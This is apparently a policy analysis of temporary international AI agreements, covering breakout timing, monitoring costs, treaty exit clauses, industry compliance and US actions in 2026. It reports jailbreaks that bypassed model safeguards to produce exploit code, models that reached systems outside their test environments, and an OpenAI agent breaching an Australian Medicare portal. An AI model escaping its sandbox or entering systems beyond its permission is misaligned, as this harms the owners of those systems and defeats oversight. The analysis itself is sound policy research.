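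Training on scattered phones and home computers is a much smaller worry. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the largest training run across separate sites so far reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that run used specialised AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could organise secretly.

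Inspectors can deter cheating without making it impossible. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a government trying to cheat inside an agreement also has to stay hidden, so a moderate chance of detection can deter it if the consequences of exposure would be serious enough. The chance required depends on how much the government could gain by cheating and how quickly.

### Catch-up time and the response window

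*Agreements Have a Clock*, a November paper by the economist Gan (2026), calculates how long a country has to respond if its rival secretly resumes development during a pause. Gan calls such a secret advance a breakout. The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI during the pause but keep adding chips.

Catch-up time is the number of months the leader could stand still and remain ahead while the follower advanced. It can be longer than the follower's original lag. Part of the follower's progress comes from its own research, and part comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. As the follower gets closer to a leader that has stopped, it has less left to learn from it. Suppose the follower's own research moves at a constant speed a, the gap in capability is G, and diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap each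 month. Then:

catch-up time = ln(1 + δG ÷ a) ÷ δ

If 80% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, δG ÷ a is 4, and the catch-up time is about twice the original lag. A follower six months behind would need about 12 months to catch up.

The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its programme. In Gan's main example, the restart time is zero, so the window at the start of the pause is also 12 months.

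The window then shrinks, although neither country's AI has improved. Gan assumes that each country's compute doubles every six months. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that the compute used in frontier training has grown about that fast over the past decade. Gan also assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research. After two years, the follower has 16 times its original compute and can do its own research four times as fast. A breakout at that point would overtake the leader in 5.74 months, yet an observer who compared the two countries' best models would see the same gap as on the first day.

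### When monitoring costs more than it is worth

Gan considers whether both governments would keep such an agreement voluntarily. In the main example, each country values a successful pause at 2.5, an open race at 1 and its own successful breakout at 3.2, in arbitrary units. If inspectors catch the cheater in time, the other country restarts and both return to the race. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1), or 32%.

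Inspectors with less time need more intensive, and therefore more expensive, monitoring to reach 32%. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring. Cooperation is therefore possible only if reaching 32% costs each country 1.5 or less.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Below the gain of 1.5? |
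|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 18.9 | 6.89 | 1.50 | Equal |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The agreement reaches the critical window of 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both governments would rather race than pay for the inspections.

Deterrence in this sense is much weaker than security. With a 32% chance of detection, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A rival willing to tolerate only a 10% chance of success would need six times as much monitoring at the start. That would cost about 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it, so monitoring would have to become less than a third as expensive before the rival would sign.

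### What lengthens or shortens the deal

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
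| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |

Matched safety research helps because it makes a successful pause safer. Gan supposes it cuts the chance of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%. Both countries then value the pause more and have less reason to break it, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. If monitoring costs half as much, 3.45 months is enough. After month 31.8 of the example's 36-month pause, too little time would remain for a cheater to catch up.

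A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to close the same six-month gap, because it would rely on its own research, which doesn't slow down as the gap closes. Deterring such a follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement couldn't start at the original price but could start at half that price.

China may be closer to this case than Gan's main example implies. In that example, the follower's own research is equivalent to 1.7% of the leader's compute. China has 1.12 million chips, about 5.5% of the world total, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, and Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. In one of Gan's variations, where the follower's own research is equivalent to about 7% of the leader's compute, the follower catches up in 9.1 months and cooperation ends at month 8. Negotiators would therefore need to know how much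 of China's progress depends on American work, but neither government has published a reliable measure.

In Gan's model, the cost of monitoring includes only resources. It leaves out the danger that inspections reveal secrets a rival can exploit, which Coe and Vaynman consider decisive in arms control. Including this danger could easily change the result. If governments thought it made monitoring about 75% more costly, no agreement could start even with a 12-month window. Leaked research methods would also speed up the follower and shorten the window. It is therefore worth paying somewhat more for inspection methods that protect secrets.

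### How far to trust the numbers

Gan presents the figures as an illustration. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the payoffs, the risks and the cost of monitoring, and says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and strategic control. The leader could also cheat, and Gan assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond. If that time also shrank as chips accumulated, cooperation could end at month 12.4.

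The level of danger also affects when cooperation is possible. The AI Futures Project's example puts the chance of catastrophe from full-speed development at 75%. With risks based on that figure, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Early in the pause, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would not restart development even after catching the follower cheating, so its threat to restart would not deter the follower. Safety research gradually makes the threat believable. If the chance of catastrophe is 25%, the threat is believable from the first day, but the agreement is worth so little more than a race that it lasts only until month 0.1.

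Gan also treats overtaking the paused leader as a strategic victory. In the same model, the leader would still be first to build AI better than top human experts, at month 39.6, because it does research much faster once it restarts. A follower would have no reason to cheat if only that milestone mattered, but it would have a strong reason if a lead of a few months let it break into military networks or disable the leader's data centres.

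This also helps explain why Gan's 12 months and Plan A's decade can both be reasonable estimates. Plan A estimates how long a hidden project would need to reach an intelligence explosion, while Gan estimates how long a follower would need to catch up with a leader that has stopped. A covert project might catch up fairly soon and still be many years from an intelligence explosion.

The trend is more reliable than any of the dates. As long as compute keeps growing during a pause, a later breakout will succeed faster. A freeze on chip production would stop that growth, but better algorithms could still shorten the time available to respond.

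### Deals of one, two and five years

A one-year deal with a firm end date is the easiest to protect against cheating. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheated from the first day would catch up only as the deal expired. Governments could rely on declarations, chip counts, cameras and switched-off chips, all of which they could start using now. The main danger is a follower with much more compute than Gan assumes, because one that could catch up in 4.4 months could do so before the deal ended.

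A two-year pause is close to the longest that could work. To catch up before it ended, a follower would have to start cheating by about month 16, when cooperation is still possible in the main example. The deal could therefore hold if everyone believed it would end on time. If governments expected to extend it, they would need matched safety research or cheaper monitoring to keep cooperating past month 18.9. If the leader took two months to restart, that delay would also undermine the deal within its first year.

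A five-year deal fails by a wide margin in Gan's main example. If the trend in catch-up time continued, cooperation would last only a little over three years, even with monitoring at half the price. Plan A includes a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, and lets compute grow throughout. It calls for destroying new chips if the deal collapses, which addresses an open breakdown, but inspectors would still have to detect secret cheating. A five-year agreement would need slower growth in compute, or monitoring that became much cheaper and faster every year.

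Any agreement longer than a year also needs a detection deadline that gets shorter over time. Suppose the parties promise at the start to detect any breakout within 12 months. If the follower cheats at month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, the inspectors have met their deadline, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found out.

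## How a temporary agreement ends, lapses or becomes permanent

A short pause is easier to protect if everyone believes it will end on time, but if the end date is certain, developers also know when to be ready to race. Negotiators could leave the date open, but then a country that dislikes the terms can't know how long they will last. Most international agreements contain exit rules, as Helfer notes in *Terminating Treaties* (2012), and the rules vary widely. Huikuri (2023) points out that a country can leave the International Monetary Fund at any time, but that no country could leave the Paris Agreement on climate change in its first three years. A country that leaves the Energy Charter Treaty must keep applying it to existing investments for 20 years.

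### Dates, reviews and conditions

A fixed date is the simplest ending, since nobody can dispute whether it has arrived. But the date doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is by then. Finke adds that developers who expect no renewal can spend the last months preparing for a bigger effort, and that lobbyists will know when to press governments.

If an agreement has a fixed end date, its limits end on that date unless the parties agree to extend them. Limits subject to a review conference usually continue unless the parties agree to change them, as in the MIRI draft, which has no end date and a review every three years.

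A third option is to end the limits once the danger has fallen. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions: a research field that has been solving alignment problems for years, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. They admit that leaders might not be able to wait for all of these. If a secret project seemed close to building superintelligence, a government might have to choose between letting it finish first and abandoning the agreement to try to beat it.

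There is little precedent for such conditions. Finke examined nine treaties and found none that specifies when its purpose has been achieved. They mainly set rules for a country that wants to leave while the problem remains.

| Treaty | Planned duration | Notice to leave | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years | Japan, which ended it for everyone |
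| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | 25 years, later made unlimited | Three months | North Korea in 2003, though many states dispute it |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | United States, 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody |
| Vienna Convention (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987) on the ozone layer | Unlimited, with no exit for four years | One year | Nobody |
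| START, 1991 | 15 years, renewable | Six months | Nobody; it expired in 2009 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Unlimited, with no exit for three years | One year | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | One year | Nobody |

Several of the weapons treaties let a country leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. When President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty, he cited possible missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states. Russia could object to the withdrawal but could not prevent it.

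A waiting period before withdrawal is a stronger restraint. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but the exit rules kept it in until November 2020, near the end of his first term, and the next president brought it back within four months. A similar wait in an AI agreement would cover several generations of models, so few governments would accept one without some way out in an emergency.

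Negotiators could also leave out an exit clause, as the UN Charter does. That would suit people who think nobody should ever build certain kinds of AI. But the lack of an exit clause does not stop a determined government from leaving. Indonesia announced in January 1965 that it was leaving the UN and stayed away for more than a year and a half.

### Finke's five-year plan

Finke compares the options by four criteria, which in order of importance are accuracy (whether the condition reflects the real danger), preservation of sovereignty (how much freedom each government keeps), verifiability (whether everyone can tell when the parties have met the condition) and precedent. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness for AI is the only condition Finke rates high for accuracy. Finke rates a fixed date low for accuracy but high for verifiability and precedent.

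This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, which the US government currently does not. A government that cared least about accuracy would prefer a fixed date to a safety condition, because Finke rates the date at least as highly on the other three criteria.

Even a frightened government would find a safety condition hard to write. The parties could ask a council of experts to estimate the chance of catastrophe over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. But governments may weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the council, or tolerate more risk, and would then resent its verdict. The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems. Companies would work hard to satisfy the list as written, whether or not their systems were safe.

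One of Finke's examples shows how easily a test can mislead. Developers paid testers to look for a way past a model's safeguards that would work on all ten harmful test requests. The testers spent 3,000 hours without finding one. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If an agreement had relied on the first test, its parties might have relaxed the limits before learning that the safeguards could be bypassed.

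Finke considers two other conditions for ending the limits. The first is a period without serious AI incidents, but this would be weak evidence about stronger models that nobody had built yet, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could stage an incident. The second is the founding of a joint AI project, but any country whose membership was essential could then keep the limits in force by refusing to join.

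Finke's own recommendation borrows from the ozone treaties. In 1985, governments that were unsure what to restrict signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them mainly to research. Two years later, they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. For AI, Finke would impose the limits immediately and set the conditions for relaxing them later. The first stage would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. These would need the parties' approval. If the parties couldn't agree, they could extend the deal by two years or end it.

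This plan lets governments start before they know what would make AI safe, and learn how safety research fares under the limits. But it has no rating for accuracy, Finke's most important criterion, because its accuracy depends on conditions nobody has written. The plan also seems to let the deal lapse if the parties agree on neither the conditions nor an extension, so a government that wanted to race could reject every proposal for five years. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of members might be enough for a decision. That would stop a small state from blocking one, but the United States and China would surely both insist on belonging to the group.

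### Why four months' notice

Under Finke's plan, a party could leave because of extraordinary events after giving four months' notice, a period based on how long it takes to build a data centre. Suppose a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a site for them, which would take about four months at the fastest pace so far. A member that gave notice that day would be free to exceed the limit at about the time the site opened. With the 12 months' notice in the MIRI draft, the outsider could have an eight-month head start.

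The calculation does not include the time members would need to notice the site. If they took two months to find it and decide what to do, the outsider's chips would be running two months before members were free to respond. But members already have data centres, and the outsider would still need time to train its model. Finke would allow a longer notice period if members could reliably predict or prevent an outsider's expansion.

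Four months' notice is fairly short. It falls at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau (2010) analysed in *Exit, No Exit*, so more than two thirds of them require at least as much.

A short notice period protects members from outsiders, but it also lets a member prepare quietly, announce its withdrawal and begin a forbidden training run four months later. Since the United States and China lead in AI, this seems a more serious danger than a newcomer catching up. The parties could generally require 12 months' notice and allow four only if inspectors confirmed that an outsider was building a large site. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

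### SALT I: a five-year freeze that lasted longer

Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) calls the 1972 Interim Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union "essentially a holding action". The agreement came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). President Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on 26 May, and it took effect on 3 October.

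The *Interim Agreement*, published in full by the Federation of American Scientists, imposed only a limited freeze. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could start building more fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, or convert launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones. The Soviet Union could have up to 950 missile launchers on 62 modern submarines, and the United States up to 710 on 44. Both could replace old missiles with better ones. The agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile, two areas where the Americans were ahead. Both countries added thousands of warheads during the 1970s.

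The negotiators saved time by leaving out what they could not settle. The Americans dropped their demand for a ban on mobile launchers, and the two sides never agreed on what counted as a "heavy" missile. Under Article VII, the interim terms would not prejudice the terms of a later agreement. Each side soon made use of this. The Soviets said the submarine limits only partly made up for American advantages, and at Senator Henry Jackson's urging, Congress asked for a future treaty that would not give the United States lower limits than the Soviet Union.

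The United States also tried to make the deadline matter by declaring that it might have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty if the two countries had no fuller agreement within five years. The five years passed without one, but the United States stayed in the treaty for another quarter of a century.

Talks on a replacement, SALT II, began in November 1972. Two years later, at Vladivostok, Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed on equal ceilings of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. Atomic Archive's *Vladivostok Agreement* records that they hoped to finish the new agreement in 1975 and have it replace the interim one in October 1977. But the talks stalled over cruise missiles and a new Soviet bomber, neither of which the interim freeze covered. AI negotiators should expect the same trouble, since a new training method that the original text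 doesn't mention could easily appear within five years.

In late September 1977, days before the freeze expired, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told President Jimmy Carter that the talks had reached the "home stretch". According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the two sides were still arguing over whether to allow 1,200 or 1,250 missiles with multiple warheads. They didn't formally extend the freeze, but the United States announced that it would keep to the limits if the Soviet Union did, and Moscow made a similar announcement.

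Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II on 18 June 1979, with the lower figure of 1,200. Six months later, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote. The treaty never came into force, but both governments promised to observe it. According to FAS, President Reagan kept to this policy for years, even while accusing Moscow of violations, and gave it up on 26 May 1986. Mutual restraint had lasted more than eight years after the five-year freeze ended.

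This suggests that an interim deal need not collapse when it expires. It also shows that temporary terms need not become permanent, since unequal limits gave way to equal ones. But each country could keep checking the other by satellite after the freeze expired, whereas inspectors might have to leave a data centre when an AI agreement ended. If they left, the two governments could still promise restraint but would have much less reason to believe each other.

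The end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, came closer to that situation. The treaty allowed only one extension, used in 2021, and inspections had stopped long before it expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the limits for another year without verification. Trump at first called this a good idea, but on the day of expiry he asked for a new treaty instead. Six days later, Wolf (2026) reported that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. *The End of New START and What's Next?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reported that month that the two countries were not actively negotiating a replacement.

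### The end of the Washington Naval Treaty

The naval treaty of 1922 ended much worse than SALT I. By giving two years' notice, any party could end it for all of them on 31 December 1936, but no earlier. Japan, whose naval leaders no longer accepted a smaller fleet than Britain's or America's, gave notice in December 1934. The powers met in London a year later, but Japan walked out when the others refused it naval equality.

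The two years of warning gave diplomats time to negotiate, but also let naval designers prepare new ships. Japanese engineers planned the Yamato, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty allowed. Britain laid down two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty expired. The naval race had resumed, although the two British ships stayed within the old weight limit because Britain, France and the United States had signed a weaker agreement in the meantime.

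Finke considers the treaty a relative success, and it limited battleship building for more than a decade. Its collapse was due more to Japan's changed ambitions than to its exit clause, and a permanent treaty might not have restrained Japan either. But battleships took years to build, whereas an AI developer with its data centre ready and its experiments done could start a training run that the agreement had forbidden within minutes of its expiry.

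### Lapse and lock-in

Some supporters of an interim deal worry most about a sudden end like this one, especially if companies have accumulated chips during the pause and there is less time to respond.

Countries that are behind have the opposite worry. The NPT recognised as nuclear powers only the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967. It was due to last 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. The countries without nuclear weapons won a stronger review process, but they could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse unless the five disarmed. China could fear something similar from a "temporary" cap that took effect while American models were ahead. So could a new company that was no longer allowed to match the models its established rivals kept selling.

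| Clause | Fear it addresses | What the parties give up |
|---|---|---|
| The limits continue until a successor takes effect | Lapse | Whoever likes the interim terms can stall the talks |
| The cap rises in steps instead of disappearing | Lapse | Developers advance before anyone is sure it is safe |
| No new chips beyond an agreed stock | Lapse | Commercial growth, and compute for safety research |
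| Inspections continue for a year after the limits end | Lapse | Some secrecy, with no limit on the rival in return |
| A firm end date, with one short extension | Lock-in | Protection, if the talks take longer |
| The interim terms do not prejudice later ones | Lock-in | Very little, but nobody has to agree on new terms |
| Each party can withdraw | Lock-in | Confidence that the others will stay |
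| The founders' extra votes expire | Lock-in | Part of the founders' reason to join early |

The most important choice is whether the limits continue or lapse if the talks fail. If they continue, a country that benefits from them has no reason to compromise, but if they lapse, a country that is better prepared to race can refuse every offer. The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat even though the interim terms continued until new ones took effect, but it was negotiating with allies over telephone traffic.

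Negotiators could arrange for a missed deadline to disadvantage both countries that want to race and those with a privileged position. The training cap would continue for one more year, while the founders' special votes and any unequal chip quotas would expire immediately. The parties would face the same choice again a year later, so they would also need to agree at the start that inspections would continue after the cap ended.

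## Whether governments can make the companies comply

Two governments can agree that inspections will continue after a training cap ends, but private companies own most of the data centres the inspectors would visit. A treaty binds states, not companies, so each state has to turn it into duties under its own law and check that companies meet them. Governments have done this with the chemical industry.

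### How the chemical weapons treaty reaches private plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention has to cover ordinary factories because many ingredients of chemical weapons have peaceful uses. Phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, is also used to make plastics. Thiodiglycol, an ingredient in inks and dyes, is one step away from mustard gas.

Each member state of the Chemical Weapons Convention must make the banned acts crimes for anyone on its territory and for its own citizens abroad. It must also name a national authority to deal with the treaty organisation in The Hague. In the United States, companies that handle more than a set amount of certain chemicals report to the Commerce Department every year. The government passes these reports to the organisation, which chooses the plants to inspect, and American officials escort its inspectors. If an owner refuses them entry, the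 government can ask a judge for a warrant.

| Type of plant | Annual amount that allows inspection | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes or uses close ingredients of weapons, such as thiodiglycol | 10 tonnes for most chemicals | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Makes chemicals with large civilian markets, such as phosgene | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Makes other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

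The organisation inspects about 240 industrial sites in a normal year. Owners can cover equipment or restrict access to protect trade secrets, as long as they find another way to answer the inspectors' questions.

Belfield proposes a similar chain for AI. A company would notify its government before a frontier training run and eventually submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear operators already do. Auditors would check how data centres are being used. For example, they could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, because a chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared run. An international agency would monitor the national regulators.

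The main penalty Belfield proposes is loss of access to chips. A company that refused oversight could not acquire enough chips for a frontier training run, and a country without a certified regulator could not import them. This would hurt an AI company far more than the civil penalty in the American chemical law, which Congress capped at $25,000 for each violation of the inspection rules.

The American experience also shows how long it can take to apply a treaty to private companies. The convention took effect in April 1997, Congress passed the law to implement it in October 1998, and inspectors first entered a commercial American plant in May 2000. At that pace, a two-year agreement on AI would expire before anyone had inspected a private data centre. Congress also let the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from sending samples abroad.

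### Why industry backed one treaty and resisted another

American chemical manufacturers helped negotiators design the inspections, opened plants for trial visits and lobbied the Senate to approve the convention. They wanted to distance themselves from poison gas and to protect their foreign sales. From 2000, members had to stop trading some chemicals with countries that had not joined, and the manufacturers' association warned that staying out could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the required number.

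Drug companies responded very differently to a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. A protocol under negotiation since 1995 would have required states to declare certain laboratories and plants and to accept visits to them, even when nobody suspected a violation. The American drug industry's association opposed these routine visits. A visitor could learn a great deal from a production strain or how a company grew it, and a false suspicion of weapons work could ruin a company's reputation.

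On 25 July 2001, the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said it would put "national security and confidential business information at risk". He also argued that the visits would not catch cheats, because a plant that makes vaccines can also make weapons and leave little trace. The talks collapsed, and the convention still has no inspections.

The drug industry's objections to the protocol had so much influence because they matched doubts that American officials already had. The American government also had secrets to protect, including biodefence projects that *The New York Times* revealed that September. European governments with large drug industries supported the protocol, so industry opposition alone does not explain its failure.

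Frontier AI resembles the drug industry more than the chemical industry. Chemical manufacturers could give up weapons at almost no cost, but a limit on frontier training would restrict the product on which an AI company's value depends. The US government also has secrets to protect, because an inspector in a commercial data centre might come across military work. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum directed security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

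### Would a treaty answer the argument about China?

Supporters of a treaty claim that it would deprive companies of their best argument against regulation, which is that regulation hands the lead to China. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), for example, warned that limits on American releases threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese companies develop and sell competing models. If China accepted the same limits and inspectors could confirm that it kept to them, an American company could no longer say that obeying them would put it behind its Chinese competitors.

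This argument holds only if the treaty covers the activity in dispute. A common cap on training would not help a company if Washington withdrew the company's finished model while a Chinese rival's model stayed on the market. Companies could also object that China would cheat, and that objection would be reasonable where verification is weak.

The protocol's failure in 2001 is another reason for doubt. The drug companies objected even though the protocol would have applied to every country that joined, because they feared the inspectors more than unequal rules. AI companies could likewise argue that a treaty would reveal their methods to China, even if it didn't let China take the lead. Inspections that measured chips and power use would largely avoid this problem, but reviews of code would not.

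The companies are not the only ones to make this argument. In 2023, *The AI power paradox* described the US and Chinese governments as more afraid of the other gaining an edge than of the technology itself. A treaty that settled this fear would already have removed the main obstacle to regulation at home. Some companies say they will accept strict rules even without a treaty. Anthropic, for example, has asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

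The chemical treaty suggests that making membership commercially valuable would be a better way to win companies over. If members sold advanced chips only to one another, a company would have a reason to want its government in the agreement. But American companies already get most of the chips they want, so this would work better on companies elsewhere.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

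The US government showed in June 2026 that it could take a frontier model off the market within hours. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was for trusted organisations that defend computer networks. Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to point out software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from revealing and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

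On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

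The order concerned foreigners because it was based on export controls. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States, but it was not written to keep Americans from using an American product. A company that could tell its foreign users from its American ones might therefore obey a similar order and still serve Americans. In its guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig already advises developers to consider whether they need controls based on nationality.

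The two sides disagreed about whether the danger justified the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It warned that if governments recalled models over such narrow bypasses, nobody could release a new one. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but others could repeat the test. A senior official complained about the company's conduct, which could have been poor even if the bypass was minor. According to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the official said that Anthropic's response to the government's concerns had damaged trust.

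On 26 June, the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) concludes that the restriction was hard to sustain while people could get similar capabilities elsewhere.

Still, officials won concessions from Anthropic by using their power to stop one product. The company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised officials expanded access to important new models before release, staff to help test them, quick notice of serious bypasses and a significant amount of computing power for government research.

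### A licence in all but name

The withdrawal came ten days after President Trump signed an executive order that ruled out mandatory licences for AI models. The order called for agencies to set up a voluntary review instead. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify for the review, using a classified test of their cyber abilities.

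Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to early testing in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). After the order against Anthropic, it was harder to tell a government request from an instruction. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July.

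*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The administration's language supports this. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

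A real licensing law, though, would give a company published criteria and a way to appeal. The administration completed its review framework in early August but kept it secret. In a letter of 9 September, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition asked Trump to release it. A month later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts that outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it bans companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban could hinder the joint testing that an international agreement would need.

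Secrecy also makes abuse easier. In an article for the Center for American Progress, Conner accepts that restricting Mythos 5 may have been legitimate, but worries that a president could hold back one company's model and approve a rival's in which the president's family had invested.

The informal system has worked partly because companies have cooperated. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system with no basis in statute. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and OpenAI accepted a delay of less than two weeks, so neither case settled what a court would allow. A company that stood to lose a year of sales would have much more reason to sue.

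A foreign government would also have trouble relying on such a system. Beijing cannot inspect an unpublished framework, and the next president could abandon it without asking Congress.

### The White House Accord

The administration took a much gentler approach in September, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX).

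*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure staff fix any problems.

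The accord created no legal duties, though its text says governments may eventually turn the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

At first it had no deadlines either, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December, each is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for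 finishing their work.

A company could therefore meet every deadline without completing an audit. It also chooses the auditor, who under the accord reports the findings to the company's own board. Still, the arrangement covers training, which a review before release can miss, and it creates records and staff that a later law could use. A government that wanted more oversight could require the auditor to send serious findings to a public agency.

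The task force may not push for that. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its vice-chairs include Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), published in early October, the task force would have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The report would then be due around the end of January, when the companies' last deadlines fall.

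### Where the companies' leverage comes from

Knowledge is the companies' most important advantage over governments. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance system. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

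Whether OpenAI was slow to notice the breach or slow to report it matters for judging the company, but much less for Australia's position. The Australian government depended on a foreign company to learn that somebody had entered the government's system. An agreement that required governments to warn one another within hours would be of little use if the company took months to give the first warning.

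The American review has a similar gap. The order lets officials see models that developers are preparing to share. Joe O'Brien notes in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* (Rosen and O'Brien) that the review may miss models that companies keep for internal use, for instance because releasing them would be dangerous. His colleague Theo Bearman adds that the test covers only cyber abilities and gives independent evaluators no apparent role. Thirty days may also be too short, since outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them.

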